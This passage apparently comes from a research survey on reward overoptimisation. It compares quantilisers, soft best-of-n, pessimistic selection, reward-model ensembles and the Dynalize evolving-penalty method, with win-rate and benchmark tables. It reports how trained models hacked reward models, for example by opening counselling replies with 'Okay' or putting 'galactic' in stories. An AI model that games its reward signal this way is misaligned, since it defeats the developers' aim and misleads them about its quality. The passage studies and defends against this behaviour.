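| Soft best-of-n | λ = 0.1 | 9.5% | 81.5% |
| Pessimistic selection | β = 0.029 | 8.2% | 84.8% |
| Quantiliser | q = 14% | 7.1% | 86.9% |

The quantiliser does best because it gives every response in the top 14% the same weight, so the overrated ones at the very top aren't favoured. The log-sigmoid reward described earlier similarly gives nearly the same reward to all responses that are already good.

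This advantage depends on choosing q well. At q = 1%, the quantiliser returns only overrated responses, while best-of-100, which has the same bound on harm, still has a true win rate of 37%. Soft best-of-n has the lowest peak, but at λ = 0.1 its true win rate stays close to 81.5% as more responses are drawn, whereas that of best-of-256 falls to 8.1%.

### Improving the reward instead

A developer can also keep the same target and make the reward harder to exploit. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste and colleagues trained several reward models and combined their scores cautiously, for instance by taking the lowest. If three reward models each overrate a random 1% of responses, independently, all three will overrate only about one response in a million. But reward models trained on the same comparisons tend to share errors, such as a preference for long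 answers, and taking the lowest score doesn't correct an error they all make.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, argue that it is hard, if not impossible, to prevent exploitation with reward models alone, even in combination. Their method, Dynalize, looks for exploits during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and can add to a list one new behaviour that the reward model seems to favour wrongly. A smaller model then checks every response for the listed behaviours and subtracts half a point for each one it finds. Dynalize drops a penalty once none of the sampled responses triggers it.

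A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained for 200 steps on clinical counselling and on creative writing. Separate benchmarks, MindEval and EQ-Bench, stood in for the true reward.

| | Counselling, best and final | Writing, best and final |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69, 3.37 | 58.9, 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92, 3.80 | 62.1, 60.5 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark scores fell. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". With penalties, the benchmark scores peaked higher and declined less. Retraining the reward model on the behaviours Dynalize had found did not prevent exploitation when the developers then trained without penalties.

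Dynalize doesn't require new human labels, but it relies on another language model to identify bad behaviour. Dynalize would not penalise an exploit that this model also rates as good. The two benchmarks are only proxies for how a patient or reader would judge the responses.

### Training, selection and evidence about the true reward

The table shows how the work above used each method and what a developer needs to know about the true reward.

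| Method | Use so far | Evidence about the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Quantiliser | Training, in games and control tasks | None for the 1/q factor, but the initial model's average harm for an actual limit |
| Soft best-of-n | Selection | Some trusted scores to choose λ |
| Best-of-Poisson | Selection | Trusted scores for one calibration set |
| Regularised best-of-n | Selection, and choosing pairs for DPO | Some trusted scores to choose b |
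| Pessimistic selection | Selection | The reward model's typical error and C, or trusted scores to choose β |
| Ensembles | Selection and training | No more than the comparisons used to train the reward models |
| Evolving penalties | Training | Another model's judgment of what counts as an exploit |

Developers can also train a model toward the targets used in selection. Soft best-of-n with many draws has the same target as RLHF, so developers already train models toward it. Huang and colleagues point to χPO, an earlier method that uses the χ² penalty during training and has the same kind of guarantee as pessimistic selection. For the other selection rules, a developer could train on the selected responses, as in best-of-n distillation, but changing q, λ or β would then require retraining the model.
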